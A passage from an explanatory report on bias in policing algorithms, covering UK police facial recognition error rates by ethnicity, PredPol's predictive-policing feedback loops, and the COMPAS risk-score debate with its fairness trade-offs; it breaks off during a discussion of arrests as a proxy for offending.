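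Britain has had a similar case. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police held Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, for almost ten hours. The burglary took place 100 miles away in a city he had never visited.

### The search tool on the Police National Database

British forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody pictures, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software came from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested it by searching for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras but also some police cadets, in a gallery of about 180,000 custody pictures (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The gallery had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

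In half of the test searches, the gallery included the volunteer's own picture, which the software should have found. In the other half it did not, so any result above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the share of searches with each outcome.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
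| False positives, white people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| False positives, Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| False positives, Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White women only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Black women only | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

Newspapers reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. This is true at a match threshold of 0.80, but white women had only about one false match in 800 searches there, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio drastically. The gap itself is not in doubt, since a difference this large between white people and the other two groups would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio between Black and white women falls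 to about 5, but far more people are affected and the gap grows from 10 to 57 percentage points.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes every false positive in this test, but the software then misses more people, and the miss rate also differs by group. It finds 98 per cent of Asian people who are in the gallery, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. At 0.85, it finds Black and white people at the same rate, about 97 per cent, and few false positives remain.

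Internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

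The fall was steeper than the laboratory's results alone would predict. Many of the lost leads may have been false. Police pictures are also often blurred or taken from above, whereas the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp. A poor picture lowers the score even when the software has found the right person. Police forces could have distinguished between the two explanations by counting how many of their earlier leads had turned out to be correct.

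The Home Office and the Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software found more than 99 per cent of people in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, that corresponds to a threshold of 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large. The real database is also about a hundred times the size of the test gallery, so false matches should be more frequent there unless the software adjusts for size.

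### What police and government did in 2026

The government had already bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The laboratory tested it and found no significant differences between groups. The algorithm found every person in the gallery and produced no false positives across a wide range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office expected to bring it into use in 2026, but by November this had been delayed. Forces will be able to adopt it from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

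In the meantime the Home Office relied on officers to catch the errors, since a trained operator and then an investigator must review each result. Inspectors examined this safeguard and published their findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, means searching with pictures taken earlier. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a result and taken inappropriate action. According to CaraComp, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match.

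Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, uses different software. POST, the British Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct. It puts the false positive rate at 0.0003 per cent, which is so low partly because the calculation includes everyone who walked past. But Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused its cameras after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than others.

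On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition, compulsory independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked who would decide whether a given use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Parliament has yet to pass the law.

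### Where the gaps come from

Training data are the most likely cause of the gaps in false positives, though the evidence is mostly indirect. The Chinese algorithms in NIST's test did not have the same problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that these faces are not inherently hard for software to tell apart. Their developers probably had more photographs of East Asian people, but NIST tested finished products and did not inspect the training sets. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training data after *Gender Shades*, but it had also changed the classifier, so its improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

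*Gender Shades* is weaker evidence about the effects of training data than many people assume. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) says that companies trained on the mostly lighter-skinned datasets, but Buolamwini and Gebru had examined benchmarks. A poor benchmark can hide a fault without having caused it. The same paper mentions a Pew Research Center study in which every model was more accurate for one gender than the other, even though all of them had been trained on equal numbers of women and men.

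Skin colour may also be the wrong variable for explaining the gap in accuracy between groups. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), a study from IBM, altered the skin tone in photographs and found that this hardly changed the gender a classifier assigned. A test with the hair cropped out showed that hair did not explain the gap either. Differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks seemed to matter more. If so, a developer adding the missing groups, perhaps from one of the newer face datasets built with consent, would need faces that vary in shape as well as skin tone.

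The British test supports the same conclusion. At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had 25 times as many false positives as Black men, although the laboratory had photographed both with the same cameras. Neither dark skin nor bad lighting can easily explain that gap, and the gallery can't explain it either, because it held equal numbers of Black women and Black men. The gap must have come from the software, and Idemia's results show that it was avoidable. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec had released the tested version in 2020 and updated it several times since, so part of the problem was that the police were using an old version.

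Image quality has a clearer effect on whether software finds the right person. Scottish inspectors found that a "sizeable portion" of custody pictures from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face matching, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Poor pictures can also give forces a reason to lower the threshold, which brings back the false positives.

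Police decisions about whom to search for also affect who is wrongly matched, because false matches tend to resemble the person in the probe. Searching for more Black suspects therefore exposes more Black people in the gallery to error. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would come up as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if the probes had the same make-up as arrests. Based on its arrest figures, white men would make up 69 per cent of the probes but 29 per cent of those wrongly listed, while Asian men would make up 7 per cent of the probes and 27 per cent of those wrongly listed. The mix of probes changes the totals a great deal, but they still show the software's bias.

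Officers' choices about whom to scan can also be skewed. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) describes checks in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and runs a search. Ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of the 271 people scanned in 2025, compared with 11 per cent of those arrested in the area and about 7 per cent of its population.

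A search can falsely match only people whose pictures are in the gallery, and the police gallery consists of people whom officers once detained. Black people were 4 per cent of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census but nearly 10 per cent of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody pictures they should have deleted, so some people risk a false match only because their pictures are still there.

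## Predictive policing: police records used as a measure of crime

Police files also contain the places and times of past crimes, and some forces use this information to decide where to patrol. Place-based predictive policing software ranks small areas by the amount of crime predicted in each during the next shift. The best-known product is PredPol. According to The Markup (2021), professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011.

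### How PredPol chooses where to send officers

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set out the method. They divide a city into boxes 150 metres square, roughly the size of a city block, and calculate a crime rate for each box:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t. The background rate μ is high if police recorded many crimes there over the past 365 days. The sum adds a term for each earlier crime, at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades.

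Suppose μ is 0.01 crimes per day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1) = 0.018 crimes per day to the expected rate, nearly tripling it. A burglary 30 days ago adds only 0.001.

The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the records. It starts with a guess for each value and calculates how likely each recorded crime is to be an aftershock of an earlier one. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

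The software's inputs are the type, place and time of each recorded crime, with nothing about race or income. A trial in Los Angeles targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers received a printed map of the 20 highest-ranked boxes in their division and were told to "get in the box" when they had time, but they could decide what to do there. Both the features and the labels come from police files, so the software predicts where police will next record a crime rather than where one will happen.

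The software predicted the location of crimes better than the department's own analysts. In one division, on days when officers did not see the predictions, 4.7 per cent of the target crimes fell inside the software's boxes and 2.1 per cent inside an analyst's. Boxes placed at random would have contained 1.0 per cent. Mohler and colleagues also report that when officers followed the software's maps for the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 per cent. Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol.

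### O'Neil's feedback loop

In *Justice in the age of big data*, an extract from her book, O'Neil (2017) accepts that predictive policing software may help reduce burglary. Her example is Reading, a poor city in Pennsylvania that bought PredPol in 2013 after cutting 45 police officers. A year later, its police chief announced that burglaries had fallen by 23 per cent, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the software.

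A department can restrict the system's data to serious crimes or add what O'Neil calls nuisance crimes, such as vagrancy, aggressive begging and the sale or use of small amounts of drugs. O'Neil would leave them out even if they helped to predict serious crimes. Many nuisance crimes enter the records only if an officer sees them. Suppose a burglary prediction brings a patrol to a poor neighbourhood, and the officers arrest two teenagers for drinking in the street. The arrests add to the neighbourhood's total, so the software ranks it higher, more officers go there, and they find more teenagers drinking. O'Neil calls geography "a highly effective proxy for race" in America's segregated cities.

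### Drug records in Oakland

Testing this argument requires knowing where crime happens, whether or not the police record it. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug use because a public health survey measures it independently of the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California (imaginary residents who match the census) to estimate the number of drug users in each part of the city. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in other areas.

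Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. Its selections would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. The algorithm reproduced the geographic pattern of the police records, with no feedback involved.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm would have sent patrols, and fed the added crimes into the next day's predictions. The algorithm predicted that crime would be increasingly concentrated in the areas it was already targeting. They chose the 20 per cent figure themselves, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop would work but not how strong one is in practice.

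Some critics pointed out that people do not always take drugs at home, where the survey-based estimate places them. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. This does not fully answer the objection, because police may mostly find people carrying drugs in the street. The 200-fold difference probably exaggerates how selective the police were, but drug use and possession away from home seem unlikely to explain all of it.

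Other critics said that PredPol did not predict drug crime at all. Lum did not dispute this, but replied that any police records, including reports from the public, will be more complete in some places than in others.

### Two districts with equal crime

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model the loop with one officer and two districts. They imagine an urn that holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

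In an invented example, districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and an officer who visits either has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a crime. Because of past patrols, A starts with 60 records and B with 40. The chance that the officer is sent to a district equals its share of the records, so on the first day the chance of a new record is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 in B. New records therefore arrive in the same 60:40 proportion as the old ones and seem to confirm them. The table gives the expected results after 1,000 days under this rule and two others.

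| How the officer chooses a district | New records in A | New records in B | A's share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to the records | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Always the district with more records | 500 | 0 | 93% |
| At random, with Ensign and colleagues' correction | about 124 | about 124 | about 53% |

Under the first rule, the initial imbalance persists but does not grow on average, although crime is equal in the two districts. Individual runs vary. Ensign and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 records for A and 40 for B, nearly every run ends with A receiving between 50 and 70 per cent of patrols. With three records for A and two for B, B would end up with the larger share in about 31 per cent of runs.

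The second rule is closer to how police use PredPol, since officers receive only the top 20 boxes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chapman and colleagues spread invented crimes at random over a map and sent patrols only to the ten highest-ranked regions. Clear hotspots had formed after 48 simulated days. When Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback, no hotspots formed.

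Predictive policing can also exaggerate a small real difference in crime between districts. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to district A and 11 per cent of visits to district B. Visits to B produce slightly more records on average, which lead to more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives every patrol, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

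This can take a very long time. For B to go from half of the patrols to three quarters, its records would have to grow about 177,000-fold. The process is much faster if the rates differ more, or if the system discards old records so that new ones count for more. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with the Oakland data in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, patrols converged entirely on the district with more estimated drug use, which should have received 57 per cent of them.

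Their correction accounts for the fact that officers find more crime in A partly because they go there more often. If the officer goes to A on 60 per cent of days, the police discard each new record from A with a probability of 60 per cent and each new record from B with a probability of 40 per cent. With a 0.5 chance that a visit to either area produces a record, the daily chance of adding one is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 in A and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 in B. Because both areas gain records at the same average rate, the initial difference between them gradually becomes a smaller share of the total.

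Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol's inputs without changing the software, and the software's predictions then fluctuated around the right proportions. But to use the correction, a police force would have to log which crimes its own officers had discovered and send patrols everywhere at least occasionally, since weighting cannot recover information about a district that patrols never visit.

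### Burglary reports and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's founders answer much of this well by pointing out that burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so reports keep arriving from districts that the software ranks low. If victims in both districts are equally likely to report crime, these reports will eventually correct for an unequal start. They also limit the runaway effect. When Ensign and colleagues' formula gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, the busier Oakland district's long-run share of patrols is about 60 per cent, close to the correct 57 per cent. With discovered crimes alone, it was 100 per cent.

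In 2018 Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests from real patrols during the Los Angeles trial, which ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a random draw decided whether officers received the software's map or one made by a human analyst. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. Over 510 days, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 70 per cent of the time.

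Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on days when the software chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of crimes in those boxes. In two divisions, the ratio of arrests to reported crimes was about the same with and without the software. In the third, it was 8.5 per cent with the software and 14.9 per cent without it.

The trial is good evidence that the software did not quickly make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It cannot show whether the arrests were fair to begin with, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because the analysts also used police records. It also could not easily detect a slow feedback loop, because days using the software alternated with days using the analysts' maps, and both relied on the same records. Arrests make up only 1.6 per cent of the department's contacts with the public, and the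 trial did not count stops and searches. Brantingham and his co-author Mohler had founded PredPol and were directors of the company.

Even they write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion over. They largely agree with O'Neil on this point. The remaining dispute is whether victims' reports are a fair measure of crime.

### Crimes that victims do not report

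If the two districts have equal crime but residents of A report 60 per cent of crimes and residents of B report 30 per cent, A ends up with two thirds of the patrols under Ensign and colleagues' model, even when officers are equally good at discovering crime in both. Their correction would not help, because it adjusts for where officers go but not for differences in how often residents report crime.

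Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this problem for Bogotá, using survey data on how often people in each district were victims of crime and how often they reported it to the police. They generated artificial crimes to match the victimization rates, then deleted some to match the reporting rates. Predicted hotspots moved away from districts with much crime and little reporting, towards districts where people reported more. This happened with both a simple moving average and a model of PredPol's type, so the aftershock formula was not the cause. This kind of bias may harm crime victims by leaving them with too little protection, whereas O'Neil and Lum mostly worry about people who get too much police attention.

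Crime data also depends on whether police record the reports they receive. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington, where middle-class residents reported crimes and police usually recorded them. Police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes at all. The last two groups would therefore look safer in the data than they were.

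Officers can also record a crime as more or less serious than it was. Semsar and colleagues summarise a study in which Brantingham altered between 2 and 20 per cent of records to test the effect on the model. Upgrading 10 per cent of crimes noticeably changed the model's estimates, but downgrading had to be extensive to do so.

In 2019 Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford used the term "dirty data" for records that come from corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing. If an officer invents the grounds for an arrest, the arrest record is false, and giving it less weight does not correct the error.

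Researchers have begun to look for such faults in police records before anyone trains a model on them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of areas that have similar crime patterns. An unusual profile would give auditors a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that crimes were missing from the records.

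### Leaked predictions and the check in Plainfield

Journalists found PredPol's reports on an unsecured server. In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that the company had sent to police across the United States between 2018 and 2021. The software disproportionately selected low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Areas with few suggested patrols tended to be whiter and richer, and many went years without a prediction.

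The leak shows who was exposed to the extra patrols, on a far larger scale than any simulation. But the predictions were not necessarily wrong, since some of those neighbourhoods may have had more burglaries. To check, the journalists would have needed a measure of crime that did not depend on police records, like the one Lum and Isaac had for drug use.

In 2023 The Markup checked predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, by PredPol, which had been renamed Geolitica, against the crimes that police later recorded there. Fewer than 1 per cent of the predictions were right. This figure can't be compared directly with the Los Angeles results, because Mohler and colleagues counted the share of crimes that fell inside a box, while The Markup counted the share of predictions that came true, which corresponds to precision. In the Los Angeles division where the software beat the analyst and caught 4.7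 per cent of crimes, 46 crimes fell inside about 4,680 boxes, so its precision was also only about 1 per cent.

Burglaries on any one block are so rare that officers who follow even a useful ranking will nearly always arrive where no burglary is about to happen. What they do while they are there then matters a great deal, as in O'Neil's example of the teenagers.

### A simulation of Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues tested how the loop behaves using Baltimore's crime records. They simulated 300 days of patrols, starting in January 2019, and compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, an older approach that maps where past crimes were densest. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers together had a 75 per cent chance. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes (all types or only aggravated assault),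 and whether residents reported 40 per cent of crimes or none. They ran each of the eight resulting scenarios 20 times.

With PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread across individual neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios. The racial gap grew in four scenarios when measured by the average share of police that Black and White neighbourhoods received, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. Where the gap narrowed, patrols had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the gap would have widened again in a longer simulation.

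PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when the data included all crimes. Such software therefore does not always act against Black residents, although it did in the Oakland simulation. A department can change who receives the extra patrols by changing which crimes it counts.

PredPol also compared fairly well with the older method. It had the smallest average racial gap in police share in five of the eight scenarios and was the most accurate in seven. But its inequalities usually grew faster, so a short test could make it look better than it would be after years of use. Lum and Isaac had already conceded that human analysts often rely on the same data and have also produced discriminatory policing. Going back to hand-drawn maps would not remove the bias in the records.

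The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. So when Semsar and colleagues report their most surprising result, that a White neighbourhood has more police than its crime warrants, they mean its recorded crime. If Baltimore's police had recorded crime more thoroughly in some neighbourhoods than in others, a comparison with true crime could look quite different. The simulation also leaves out deterrence, the main reason for sending patrols.

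### Lists of people, and where the tools stand now

Chicago's police used prediction to single out people as well as places. In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the city's South Side, to warn him against committing further crimes. Lum and Isaac write that he had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", a forecast of who might become involved in violence, based on arrest data and location.

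A list like this has the same weakness as a crime map, because people whom police stop frequently have more chances to be arrested. It can also harm people more directly. A wrong prediction about a block sends a patrol car there for part of a shift, whereas police came to McDaniel's home.

Several American cities have since stopped using or banned place-based prediction. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020 after years of local resistance and national criticism, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. That June, Santa Cruz, PredPol's home city, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021. Baltimore had begun using such tools in about 2018.

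Amnesty International UK called for a ban on predictive policing in a 2025 report. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics, most of whom already worked on racial bias in policing. All three groups that rated hotspot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. But all four groups that rated predictions about individuals said police should not use them.

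Jorgensen and colleagues also write that evaluations have not found evidence that tools such as PredPol prevent crime. This conflicts with the 7.4 per cent reduction in the Los Angeles trial, but Brantingham and colleagues later noted that crime had also fallen by 3.5 per cent under the analysts' maps, and that the estimates were too imprecise to prove the software was better.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some police uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, which obliges forces to assess the impact of those uses and keep humans in charge. Critics say its exceptions for law enforcement are very broad. Britain relies mostly on voluntary rules. Its government has a public register for algorithmic tools, but police forces do not have to use it and had made only two entries by 2025.

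## Reoffending scores: rearrest as a label and the conflict between fairness tests

American courts use predictions about individuals far more widely than Chicago's police did with their heat list. Pollanen notes in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) that tools score more than a million defendants a year before trial. The scores estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and can influence bail, sentencing and parole.

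### What the questionnaires ask

The LSI-R, the questionnaire in O'Neil's book, dates from 1995. Prisoners answer questions about their previous convictions, the part that drugs and other people played in the offence, and whether their friends and relatives have criminal records. Statisticians compared earlier prisoners' answers with their later reoffending, and gave more points to the answers most strongly correlated with reoffending. The total determines whether a person is rated low, medium or high risk. When O'Neil was writing, Rhode Island used the rating only to choose prisoners for programmes to reduce reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used it to guide sentencing.

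O'Neil objects to using reoffending scores in sentencing. She argues that if a prosecutor brought up the criminal record of a defendant's brother, any decent defence lawyer would protest and a serious judge would agree. She also describes a feedback loop. A high score can lead to a longer sentence, served among other criminals, and make it harder to find a job afterwards, so the score helps bring about the crime it predicted.

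COMPAS is a newer commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Northpointe developed it in the late 1990s to help prison and probation staff plan their work with offenders, not for sentencing. Its core scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from records. Defendants are scored from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, violent reoffending and failing to appear in court, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that Northpointe disclosed that the formula includes education and employment but kept the calculation secret. The data behind the formula are not public either, so outsiders can test only its results.

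*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that most places leave the decision to release a defendant to the judge, though Kentucky automatically releases some defendants with low risk scores. Depending on the tool, the label "high risk" can correspond to a predicted chance of rearrest anywhere between 10 and 42 per cent.

### ProPublica's test in Broward County

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

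ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The table covers the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in the main test, which counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had scored as low risk.

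| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

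Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the ratio rose to about three. Differences in criminal record explain part of this gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that the odds of a false positive were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

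### Northpointe's reply and a mistake in the data

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, which ProPublica's own precision figures support. Other critics showed that Black and white defendants with the same score had a similar chance of a new arrest, a property called calibration. Judges have good reason to want calibration, because without it a score of 7 would indicate different risks for Black and white defendants, and a judge would have a reason to consider race when reading the score.

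In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica had kept people in its data if it could follow them for two years or if police arrested them again within two years. Its records ended too soon to follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for the full two years, so people scored after that date were included only if they had been rearrested. This selection bias added 998 people and raised the overall rearrest rate from 36 to 45 per cent.

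Without those 998 people, precision falls to 55 per cent for Black defendants and 49 per cent for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and slightly weakens Northpointe's claim of similar precision.

### Why equal precision produces unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Take a group of N people with base rate p. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. If PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

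FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula explains why the false positive rates differed in the earlier example of a benefits agency. For both groups, the agency's model had a precision of 50 per cent and missed 40 per cent of the claims that contained an error. Group A's base rate is 20 per cent, so its false positive rate is 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. Group B's base rate is 40 per cent, so its false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 40 per cent.

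The agency could instead give group A the same error rates as group B. The model would then flag 60 of group A's claims correctly and 160 wrongly, and its precision for group A would fall to 27 per cent. Or the agency could keep precision at 50 per cent and lower group B's false positive rate to 15 per cent, but the model would miss more than three quarters of the group B claims that contain an error. When base rates differ, a tool can have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups only in extreme cases, such as when its flags are never wrong.

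In ProPublica's figures, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, mainly because COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants.

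Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. Their first condition is that a score of 30 per cent means a 30 per cent chance of reoffending in each group. The other two are that people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't reoffend do too. A method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts every case with certainty. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets the conditions, but it doesn't distinguish people who will reoffend from those who won't.

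The proof applies to scores produced by any method, so judges who estimate risk themselves face the same conflict between fairness tests. The city of Amsterdam also faced it with a model for checking welfare applications.

### Gaps that can still shrink

Narrowing one gap need not widen another, although the theorem rules out closing every gap completely. Suppose better information had allowed COMPAS to identify 75 more of the white defendants who had a new arrest, while adding 11 false positives. The false negative rate for white defendants would fall from 48 to 40 per cent, their precision would rise from 59 to 62 per cent, and their false positive rate would rise from 23 to 24 per cent. All three figures would be closer to those for Black defendants.

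Chouldechova also found that allowing precision to differ even slightly between groups makes many more combinations of error rates possible. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that combining many models trained on the Broward data matched the best earlier accuracy, with false positive rates that differed between groups by only about 2 to 3 percentage points. If base rates differ, the identity still requires a difference in precision or false negative rates, but a court may find that difference easier to accept. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose allowing a small gap in false negative rates instead of requiring exact equality.

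The harm from a gap depends on how courts use the score. Suppose a higher-risk score adds ten months to a sentence. Among people who would have no new arrest, Black defendants in Broward County would serve on average 2.1 months more than white defendants (ten months times the gap of 21 percentage points). If a high score instead led to a place on a training programme, as in Rhode Island, the same gap would mean more help for Black defendants. Northpointe's test gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot show whether a particular use of COMPAS is fair.

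### How closely arrests track offending

All of these calculations treat a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably reoffended without being arrested. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

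Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied how well arrests reflect violent offending. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. The records include the offender's race even when police made no arrest.

| Share of incidents that led to an arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
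|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

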